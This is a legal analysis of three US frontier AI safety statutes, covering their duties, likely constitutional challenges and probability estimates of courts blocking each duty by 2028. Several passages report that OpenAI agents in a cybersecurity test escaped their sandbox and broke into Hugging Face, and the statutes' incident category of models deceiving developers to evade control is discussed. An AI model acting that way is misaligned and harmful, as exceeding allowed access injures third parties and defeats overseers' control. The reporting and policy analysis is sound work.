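The three frontier statutes share most of their wording, including whole definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as following one "core regulatory template." A ruling on one would therefore carry weight in cases about the others, but they differ on some points that a judge would probably notice.

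SB 53 came first and has applied since January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it. She signed the revision on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The Illinois House had passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

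The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
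| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Report at a model's release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Confidential, normally every three months | Same | Same |
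| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

### Who must comply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

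Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report at release, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company would therefore struggle to show the credible threat of enforcement it needs for standing. In California, it could argue that the state might enforce these duties through its general unfair competition law, as the state probably would with AB 2013.

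The operations count is the least vague term in the statutes, but it may miss the models that matter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. That figure includes reinforcement learning, which the statutes would also count, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

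Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. California and New York define the term as a company that "has trained" a frontier model, so one model over the threshold is enough, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread thought Anthropic's largest models probably exceed it. Illinois says "trains," which leaves a little room to argue that a developer no longer qualifies once it returns to smaller training runs. But the release and incident reports cover only frontier models, so Anthropic could release a highly capable model below the threshold without publishing a report.

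In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR reported in August. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the break-in outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The statutes' definition of a critical safety incident was also an obstacle, because it requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, unless a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. The break-in would qualify only on that last ground, if at all.

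The line also limits who can sue, because a company whose models all fall below it has nothing to challenge. A plaintiff would have to reveal, at least to the judge, that it has trained or intends to train a model over the line, and developers usually keep their computing figures secret.

A developer with standing could use Anthropic's disclosure to challenge the law. Under strict or intermediate scrutiny, it would argue that the law burdens some companies' speech while exempting models that are just as dangerous. The state could answer that legislatures may address a problem in stages. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may later need regulating, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, though it expects the change to affect it more than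 most of its competitors. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do. That would fit the danger better, but it would be less clear than a numerical threshold, and a developer might not know whether the law covered a model until it had finished testing it.

### The published safety framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics. The topics include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

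The nearest precedent is probably a 2003 California law in the same division of the state's business code as SB 53. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it, and no court appears to have blocked it on free speech grounds. A second comparison is with federal rules that have required chemical plants since 1999 to file accident-prevention plans describing a worst-case release. The public can read those plans, though Congress restricted online access to the worst-case sections for fear of terrorism.

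A challenger would prefer to compare the framework with California's requirement that companies report on risks to children, which the Ninth Circuit blocked. That requirement also made a company plan to reduce dangers in its own product, but the reports concerned lawful speech, while most of a safety framework concerns testing, security and internal management.

The test a court applies depends on whether a framework is commercial speech. A business customer may well consult a framework before buying access to a model, but most readers will not be buyers. The findings in SB 53 and the RAISE Act each mention consumer protection only once and mostly discuss public trust and safety. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to connect disclosures to products and their users, which all three states could have done better for this duty. If a court found the framework noncommercial, it would apply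 strict scrutiny, and the state would have to show why a confidential filing would not be enough.

Because the developer writes the framework itself, it need not repeat an official message, and it can state that it does not use outside assessors. However, it faces a penalty if it does not follow what it wrote. That gives it a reason to promise little, and a challenger could argue that the law punishes candor. This objection is not strong, because the Federal Trade Commission already takes action against companies that break their own privacy policies.

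New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to say how it "approaches" them. "Handles" calls for facts about current practice, which helps the state, but "in detail" gives a judge more reason to think the rule requires too much.

A court that objected only to the publication requirement could delete the words "and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" and leave the rest, much as the Supreme Court deleted "or indecent" from the CDA. Developers would still have to write a framework and comply with it, and the attorney general could still penalize a breach.

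### Two objections to "catastrophic risk"

All three statutes define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
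- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

**Is it vague?** The definition sets exact numbers for the harm but none for its likelihood. Two careful developers could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster but disagree about whether that risk is "material." Securities law has faced the same problem for decades. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so a small chance of an enormous loss can count.

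The state has an even stronger reply for the framework, because each developer sets its own thresholds. The attorney general can penalize a developer for failing to publish or follow its framework, but not merely for choosing a threshold that others consider too high. Vagueness matters more for incident reports and false statements, where a wrong guess about the law's meaning could lead directly to a penalty.

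The exceptions may cause more trouble than the definition. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form." Most facts about dangerous pathogens appear somewhere in the scientific literature, and a model helps by collecting them, explaining them and correcting the user's mistakes. A developer could read the exception so broadly that almost no risk from biological help would count. That ambiguity weakens the law more than it hurts developers, so a developer would have trouble challenging it in court.

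New York is in the best position to clear up these doubts. In *Hoffman Estates* the Supreme Court noted that a business may be able to resolve an unclear rule by asking the agency that enforces it, and the RAISE Act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to write rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. New York's first text was weaker, and Hochul wrote when she signed it that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A challenger might quote her, but the legislature has since replaced that text with California's definitions.

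**Does it force a company to take sides?** A developer could cite the weedkiller ruling and argue that the statutes make it discuss its products on the state's assumption that they might kill people, even though experts disagree about that danger. Under the reasoning of the AB 587 case, even an answer that denies the danger reveals an opinion on a contested subject.

The comparison fails on one important point, because no frontier statute requires a developer to call its model dangerous. A company may write that it tested its models and found no catastrophic capability, and it can define its thresholds as it likes. The findings in SB 53 are also cautious, stating that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could" have dangerous capabilities. But a developer that thinks catastrophic risk is science fiction must still produce a plan for dealing with it, and a judge who dislikes compelled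 speech might think that is enough to make the disclosure controversial.

### The report at a model's release

Any frontier developer must publish seven items before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. These are ordinary product facts, and a court would probably uphold the requirement under *Zauderer*, or under *Central Hudson* if it followed Judge Bernal in the AB 2013 case.

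Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The requirement to report results is easier to challenge, because a developer might have to disclose that its model came close to a dangerous threshold. The state can reply that it asks only what tests the company ran and what they showed. This duty also fits the commercial speech doctrine better than the framework requirement does, since it concerns a particular model that people are about to use.

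SB 53 and its copies accept a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model, so the extra burden is light. Developers can redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the kind of material removed and the reason, and keep the full version for five years. A developer that challenged one of these statutes with the takings claim xAI brought against AB 2013 would have to explain why redaction did not protect its trade secrets.

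Illinois requires release reports starting in January 2027, and they must summarize assessments made under the developer's framework. But the law does not require a framework until 2028, so a developer without one could reasonably say that it has nothing to summarize in the first year.

### Incident reports and confidential summaries

Developers must report a critical safety incident to a state emergency or financial services office within the time shown in the table, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The legislatures exempted these reports from public-records laws.

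The state's strongest argument is that companies already file many reports of this kind. Two cases about confidential filings reached different results. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment firm's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and declined to rule on publication because the agency had not yet published anything. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities file the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret but had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the filings online. The Court based that decision on donors' freedom to associate without fear of reprisal, which an incident report does not threaten.

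The developer's best argument concerns the last category of incident, in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk," because engineers may disagree about whether a model deceived anyone or just made a mistake. California's 15-day reporting limit runs from "discovering" the incident. The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois has a clearer starting point, since it can run from the moment the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Giving developers 15 days from that point would be better than what any of the three states chose. A corporation can't refuse to report on grounds of self-incrimination, because the Fifth Amendment privilege does not protect corporations.

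Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are not commercial speech in the ordinary sense, since the model may never go on sale. California's legislators reduced the legal risk late in the process by making the summaries confidential instead of public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final amendments. The rule also covers only assessments the company has already made, so the summaries mostly repeat existing work.

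New York's RAISE Act puts the duty to send these summaries in section 1422, but its confidentiality clause mistakenly refers to summaries under section 1421. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it, but a developer with sensitive information would want the error fixed. Illinois made a similar mistake. Its statute shields whistleblower reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

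### The yearly audit in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework, release and transparency rules. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may ban copying or require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement.

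A duty to hire an auditor and give it access to company records regulates conduct, and public companies have had to hire independent accountants since the 1930s. The duty to publish raises the speech problem, because the developer must post somebody else's criticism of it on its own website. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let California force a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. The D.C. Circuit later struck down a federal rule that made some manufacturers announce that their products had "not been found" free of minerals that finance war in Congo, but it left their duty to investigate and report in place.

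Illinois can answer that the developer chooses the auditor and that the report covers compliance with stated rules, not the auditor's political views. It could remove most of the risk by publishing the reports itself.

The wording also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which accountants have but AI safety specialists mostly lack. The audit covers all of section 10, including its ban on misleading statements, so an auditor would apparently have to decide whether the developer's executives had misled the public about catastrophic risk. Under the draft Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), federally licensed auditors would assess every six months whether a developer's efforts to reduce risk were "adequate," which requires much more judgment than checking compliance.

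**The Fourth Amendment.** An audit may also be a warrantless search of a company's private papers. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court held that a business must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. It exempted industries with a long history of close regulation, but counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Illinois could not sensibly argue that frontier AI falls within that exemption.

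Illinois has a stronger argument that the audit is a reasonable search than that a private auditor's review is not a government search at all. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests that private railroads ran under federal rules as government searches, though it found them reasonable. Illinois can point out that the developer picks the auditor, sets the security rules and knows the date in advance, and that officials see only a redacted report. If the developer refuses an audit, the attorney general has to sue, so a judge would hear the developer's objections before it paid anything.

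A developer could reply that it would still risk a penalty of up to $1 million if it lost, and more in later years. The legislature could fix this by letting developers ask a court to limit an audit without risking a penalty while the judge decides. The federal draft is more vulnerable on this point because an official could order extra audits, for instance after an incident, which looks more like the police officer's demand in *Patel*.

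Regular filings can raise the same problem. In 2019 a federal judge relied partly on *Patel* to block a New York City ordinance that made Airbnb and similar sites hand over data on their hosts every month. The quarterly risk summaries differ because the developer writes them for the state and gives up no records about its customers.

### False statements about risk

All three statutes bar frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. An exception protects good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances."

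The First Amendment can protect false statements, as the Supreme Court held when it struck down a ban on lying about military medals. The frontier statutes do not require the attorney general to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money. Their ban on false statements is not limited to advertising, so it could cover an executive's newspaper article arguing that critics exaggerate the danger of the company's model. The company could be penalized even if the executive honestly but carelessly underestimated the danger. A public official suing for libel has to prove more, namely that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

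The state would rely on *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court held, four to three, that Nike's public letters and press releases about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech. The First Amendment does not protect false commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case without deciding it. The state can also point out that the ban covers only statements about the developer's own models, and that courts in securities cases distinguish an honest opinion from a false statement of fact.

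The part of the ban that covers frameworks is much safer, because whether a company ran the tests it promised is a question of fact. Legislators could reduce the risk to the part that covers general statements about risk by limiting it to required documents and to statements made to customers, investors or the state.

### Whistleblowers and ownership filings

Whistleblower rules are the easiest to defend. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employment law has included similar rules for decades, and courts would probably apply rational-basis review. A developer could object that the rules endanger its trade secrets, but a 2016 federal law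 already protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to the government to report a suspected crime. The duty to notify staff of their rights compels speech, but workplaces commonly post similar notices. California dropped contractors from its protections before passing the law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labor law protects employees who report dangers to the public.

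Ownership filings have the most awkward wording, though they look harmless. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current statement on file. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. Each large developer must also pay its share of the cost of running the program. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. Illinois copied most of these provisions.

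Governments have long required companies to reveal their owners, and the donor case does little to help a developer, because people usually buy shares to make money, not to express a view. But a rule that forbids deployment without a filing resembles a license. Under the text, officials cannot refuse a complete statement, which distinguishes this rule from the encryption permits in *Bernstein*. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office," however, so officials could add questions and treat a statement as incomplete. New York could avoid the issue by requiring developers to file and fining those that don't, without forbidding them to operate. Another small flaw is that both states' penalty clauses refer to a "large frontier model," a term neither statute defines.

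The RAISE Act's rulemaking clause carries a similar risk because it lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements. New York could later adopt a rule more vulnerable to legal challenge than anything in the statute, though a court would probably not hear one until the office had written the rule.

### Powers to stop a model

None of the three statutes expressly lets an official halt a release, but all three preserve remedies under other laws. New York's attorney general can already seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law, so a developer that ignored the RAISE Act for months might face one.

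California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024. SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, undergo yearly audits, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 a year later with the same computing threshold, though Anthropic's disclosure suggests his objection was sound.

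SB 1047 was tougher than SB 53, but it would have been easier to defend in some respects. Its main duties concerned how a company built and controlled its models, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information, which invites a First Amendment claim. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard was loose, but juries apply much the same standard in negligence cases. The law would have been harder to defend if the state had tried to stop a developer from publishing model weights. An injunction issued before anyone had suffered harm would look like a prior restraint, and the judge would have had to decide how dangerous the model was from evidence that experts disputed.

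The federal proposals raise the same question more directly. The Great American AI Act would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The Senate draft goes further and would create a power to block unsafe models.

The closest precedent for blocking dangerous technical information is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. The ruling shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the possible harm is large enough. The way the case ended suggests that timing also matters, because a court order against one developer does not restrict an equivalent model that another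 has already released.

If customers could reach the model only through the company's servers, the main constitutional limit on such an order would be due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's needs. Courts let officials act before a hearing in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors shut down a dangerous mine at once, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. A blocking power with written criteria, a short time limit and a quick appeal would resemble that law. If a federal agency imposed the fines without going to court, a developer could also invoke *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which gave people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury.

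An order to correct a model could also raise a speech claim. If an official told a developer to retrain its model to stop giving certain answers, the developer would cite *Chiles v. Salazar*. A statute could reduce that risk by letting officials name the danger the developer must remove and letting the developer choose how to remove it.

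## How likely each kind of duty is to be blocked

Few duties in the frontier statutes look unconstitutional, but whether a court will block them depends on more than legal merit. A legally weak law can stay in force for years if nobody sues. When someone does sue, a single judge can halt the law for months even if it is sound. A forecast therefore has to consider who might sue and how long an order would last, as well as which side has the better argument.

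A duty counts as blocked in this forecast if, on December 31, 2028, a court order stops the government from enforcing it against at least one developer in at least one state that imposes it. The order may be preliminary or final. A judgment that throws out a state's penalty claim because the duty is unconstitutional also counts. Displacement by a new act of Congress is a separate event, and the estimates assume that the statutes stay on the books as now written. The formula is:

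*chance of being blocked = chance of a challenge × chance of an order, given a challenge × chance that the order still stands on that date*

All the estimates are this report's own. The starting rates come from the count of 34 internet laws, and the adjustments are judgments that readers can replace with their own.

### Who would sue, and when

The developers with the most at stake have been asking for more regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and has argued that any federal preemption of state AI laws should be "construed narrowly" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Terms.Law (2026), a California lawyer's commentary on a Politico report, concludes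 that both companies spend money on lobbying and rival super PACs to shape state AI laws, not to stop them.

xAI is the likeliest plaintiff because it has already sued three states over AI laws. But its main complaint about AB 2013 was that the law created a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The frontier statutes let developers redact their secrets, and xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a bare-bones document, so it has less reason to attack them.

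Google and Meta could sue through NetChoice. Its latest California suit attacks AB 56, the social media warning law, for making platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. That objection is weak against a safety framework requirement, because the developer writes the framework, but stronger against Illinois's rule on publishing audit reports.

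The federal government could also sue. The New Republic reported that a draft of President Trump's executive order called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law," but the order he signed did not single it out. Jung points out that the Justice Department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would have more difficulty suing on its own.

Challengers usually sue before a law takes effect. xAI sued three days before AB 2013 took effect and five days before Minnesota's nudification ban did, and NetChoice sued over AB 56 about two months ahead. No known suit challenges the frontier statutes, although SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the other two take effect in less than four weeks. Waiting can hurt a challenger, as it did xAI in Minnesota. The next natural time to sue is late 2027, just before Illinois's framework and audit duties begin. A suit then would leave time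 for a first ruling, since Judge Bernal ruled on xAI's request in the AB 2013 case about nine weeks after the company sued.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A company that would never sue over a statute may still challenge it when the state enforces it. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). OpenAI denied the claim, and the attorney general's office gave a non-committal answer.

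On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not under SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. Neither that article nor the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions an SB 53 claim.

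A state emergency services official had already told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

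SB 53 could still enter the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own safety policies, and SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its published framework. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. If the state relied on SB 53, OpenAI could argue that the statute compels speech. That defense would be awkward for OpenAI, which wants SB 53 strengthened and told Boone that it would "engage constructively" with the attorney general.

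A second suit could raise the same question. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A ruling against SB 53 in that case would help later challengers, but it wouldn't by itself stop the state from enforcing the statute.

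### The published safety framework, step by step

**The duty has an estimated 30 percent chance of being challenged in court.** In 2025, ten of the 18 states (56 percent) with laws on minors' use of social media were in litigation over them. The rate for frontier statutes should be much lower, because most companies covered by the social media laws opposed them. Reasonable estimates of the chance of a challenge are 14 percent for xAI, 7 percent for a trade association or another developer, 6 percent for the federal government, and 7 percent for a defendant in an enforcement case. If these are roughly independent, the chance that nobody challenges the duty is 0.86 × 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.93, or 0.70.

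**If the framework duty is challenged, the estimated chance of an order against it is 37 percent.** Judges ruled against 32 of the 34 internet laws at some stage, and 22 remain blocked. But the framework duty applies to developers based on their computing power and revenue, so the closer comparison is with the eight laws whose scope did not depend on the topic of speech. Judges ruled against six of those at some stage. The standard correction for small samples turns six out of eight into seven out of ten, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Three features of the framework duty change those odds.

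| Adjustment | Multiply odds by | New odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 2.33 | 70% |
| The duty burdens no reader or user, whereas four of the six losing laws kept people off a service or checked their age | 1/3 | 0.78 | 44% |
| The state picks the topics and asks for plans, as in the reporting laws that lost in the Ninth Circuit | 1.5 | 1.17 | 54% |
| Developers already publish such documents, and a late suit or a defense raised in state court may not produce an order by the end of 2028 | 1/2 | 0.58 | 37% |

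The first adjustment matters most and could easily be a half instead of a third, which would raise the result to 47 percent.

**I estimate a 65 percent chance that the order still stands.** Three of the six rulings against laws in the comparison group have held, and the same correction leaves that rate at 50 percent. My estimate is higher because an order against a frontier statute would probably be less than two years old on the date that counts, and states often need a year or more to overturn an injunction. The injunction against Georgia's parental-consent law lasted 16 months, though the one against Texas's app-store law lasted only about six.

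Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.65 = 0.07, or 7 percent. Plausible ranges are 15 to 50 percent for a challenge, 20 to 55 percent for an order and 50 to 80 percent for its survival. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1.5 percent, and the highest 22 percent. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the range in the next table is slightly narrower.

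### Estimates for each duty

| Duty | Challenge | Order, given a challenge | Order still stands | Blocked at the end of 2028 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the auditor's findings (Illinois) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 9% | 2–25% |
| Publish a safety framework | 30% | 37% | 65% | 7% | 2–20% |
| Publish risk results at a model's release | 25% | 35% | 65% | 6% | 1–18% |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 20% | 35% | 65% | 5% | 1–15% |
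| Hire an auditor and open records to it (Illinois) | 20% | 20% | 75% | 3% | 1–12% |
| Send the state confidential summaries of internal risk | 20% | 25% | 60% | 3% | 1–10% |
| Publish basic product facts at release | 25% | 15% | 60% | 2% | under 1–8% |
| Report serious incidents to the state | 20% | 15% | 60% | 2% | under 1–8% |
| Follow the framework, including its security measures | 20% | 10% | 60% | 1% | under 1–6% |
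| File ownership statements (New York and Illinois) | 15% | 15% | 60% | 1% | under 1–6% |
| Protect whistleblowers | 10% | 5% | 60% | under 1% | under 1–3% |
| At least one of these duties | 35% | 50% | 70% | 12% | 4–30% |

The Illinois publication rule ranks first because someone else writes what the developer must publish, and because any order against the rule would be recent. The ban on misleading statements is probably as vulnerable in law as the framework duty, but it is less likely to be challenged because a developer that sued in advance would have to explain which misleading statements it wanted to make. Duties to follow a plan, protect staff and report privately are much less likely to be blocked because they require little or no public speech.

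The table omits the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models because it isn't law. If Congress created such a power in 2027, the chance of a challenge would be perhaps 50 percent, far higher than for anything the states now require, because a company that lost a product launch would have a lot to gain by suing. If there were a challenge, a court would be perhaps 30 percent likely to block the power, and its order would be perhaps 60 percent likely to stand, so the overall chance of a lasting block would be about 9 percent. The chance of a court stopping a government order against openly published weights might be twice as high, because a ban on publishing resembles a prior restraint.

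### Why the estimates move together

If rulings on the eleven duties in the table were independent, the chance of at least one being blocked would be about 33 percent, not 12 percent. But a developer that sues will probably challenge several duties at once before the same judge, and the three statutes share most of their wording. Most importantly, a single appeals court ruling could change the odds for every duty to publish.

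The Ninth Circuit's decision in xAI's appeal over AB 2013 is the nearest such ruling. The next table shows three possible outcomes, with recalculated estimates for the framework duty and the incident reports under each. The three percentages in each cell are the chances of a challenge, of an order and of the order standing.

| Ninth Circuit ruling | Chance | Publish a safety framework | Report serious incidents |
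|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ruling for xAI: strict scrutiny for most disclosure laws | 10% | 60% × 70% × 75% = 32% | 35% × 30% × 65% = 7% |
| Narrow ruling for either side | 65% | 30% × 35% × 55% = 6% | 20% × 10% × 60% = 1% |
| Broad ruling for California: lenient review for factual disclosures | 25% | 20% × 20% × 50% = 2% | 15% × 5% × 50% = under 1% |
| Weighted average | | 7% | 2% |

The framework duty would be about five times as likely to be blocked after a broad win for xAI as after a narrow ruling. A broad ruling would bind trial judges in California, who would hear most challenges to SB 53, and would encourage developers to try xAI's argument in New York and Illinois. It is only about 10 percent likely, but it accounts for more than two-fifths of the total risk to the framework duty. It would add much less to the risk for incident reports, which are confidential.

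A narrow win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness belongs in the middle row. Transformer reports that such a ruling would probably threaten other AI transparency laws less than one on free-speech grounds.

### Lawyers' predictions and displacement by Congress

Lawyers and advocates have made predictions without giving probabilities. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low." Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which filed that brief, also expects the courts to favor the state. Their forecasts are consistent with a 10 percent chance of a broad xAI victory, although both want the state to win. Rashkovich also warned that if companies keep asking for preliminary injunctions, the laws could end up "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably."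 A duty could therefore be suspended for much of 2028 and still be in force on December 31, and the estimates would not reflect the suspension.

Jung concludes in a June 2026 article that a patchwork of state laws "seems inevitable," because Congress is gridlocked and lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time. Jung counts the Colorado case as a win for the Justice Department's task force, although the state agreed to the order in that case. Terms.Law wrote in July that the industry itself had ended the expectation that Congress would soon override state AI laws.

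Both commentators wrote before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21 or before its consequences were clear. A federal law now seems more likely because more people in both parties want rules for frontier developers. But the change of control in Congress and the Senate's 60-vote requirement make broad preemption difficult.

There is an estimated 20 percent chance, with a range of 10 to 35, that a new act of Congress will displace the states' framework duty by the end of 2028. That is almost three times the estimated 7 percent chance that a court will block the duty. Displacement would also end most lawsuits over the duty, and allowing for this lowers the 7 percent estimate to about 6. A court order would probably leave nothing in place of the framework, while the leading federal bills would require a similar one.

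### What would make the estimates wrong

The chance of a challenge is the least certain number. If a suit over the framework duty were certain, the estimate would rise from 7 percent to 24 percent. The other two factors may also be too low for the suits that are actually filed, because companies are more likely to sue when their lawyers think they can win. Developers who don't sue now could bring a strong case later, after a judge in another lawsuit had accepted an argument they could use. Dropping all the adjustments and applying the 65 percent rate for the 34 internet laws would put the framework duty at about 20 percent, near the top of its range.

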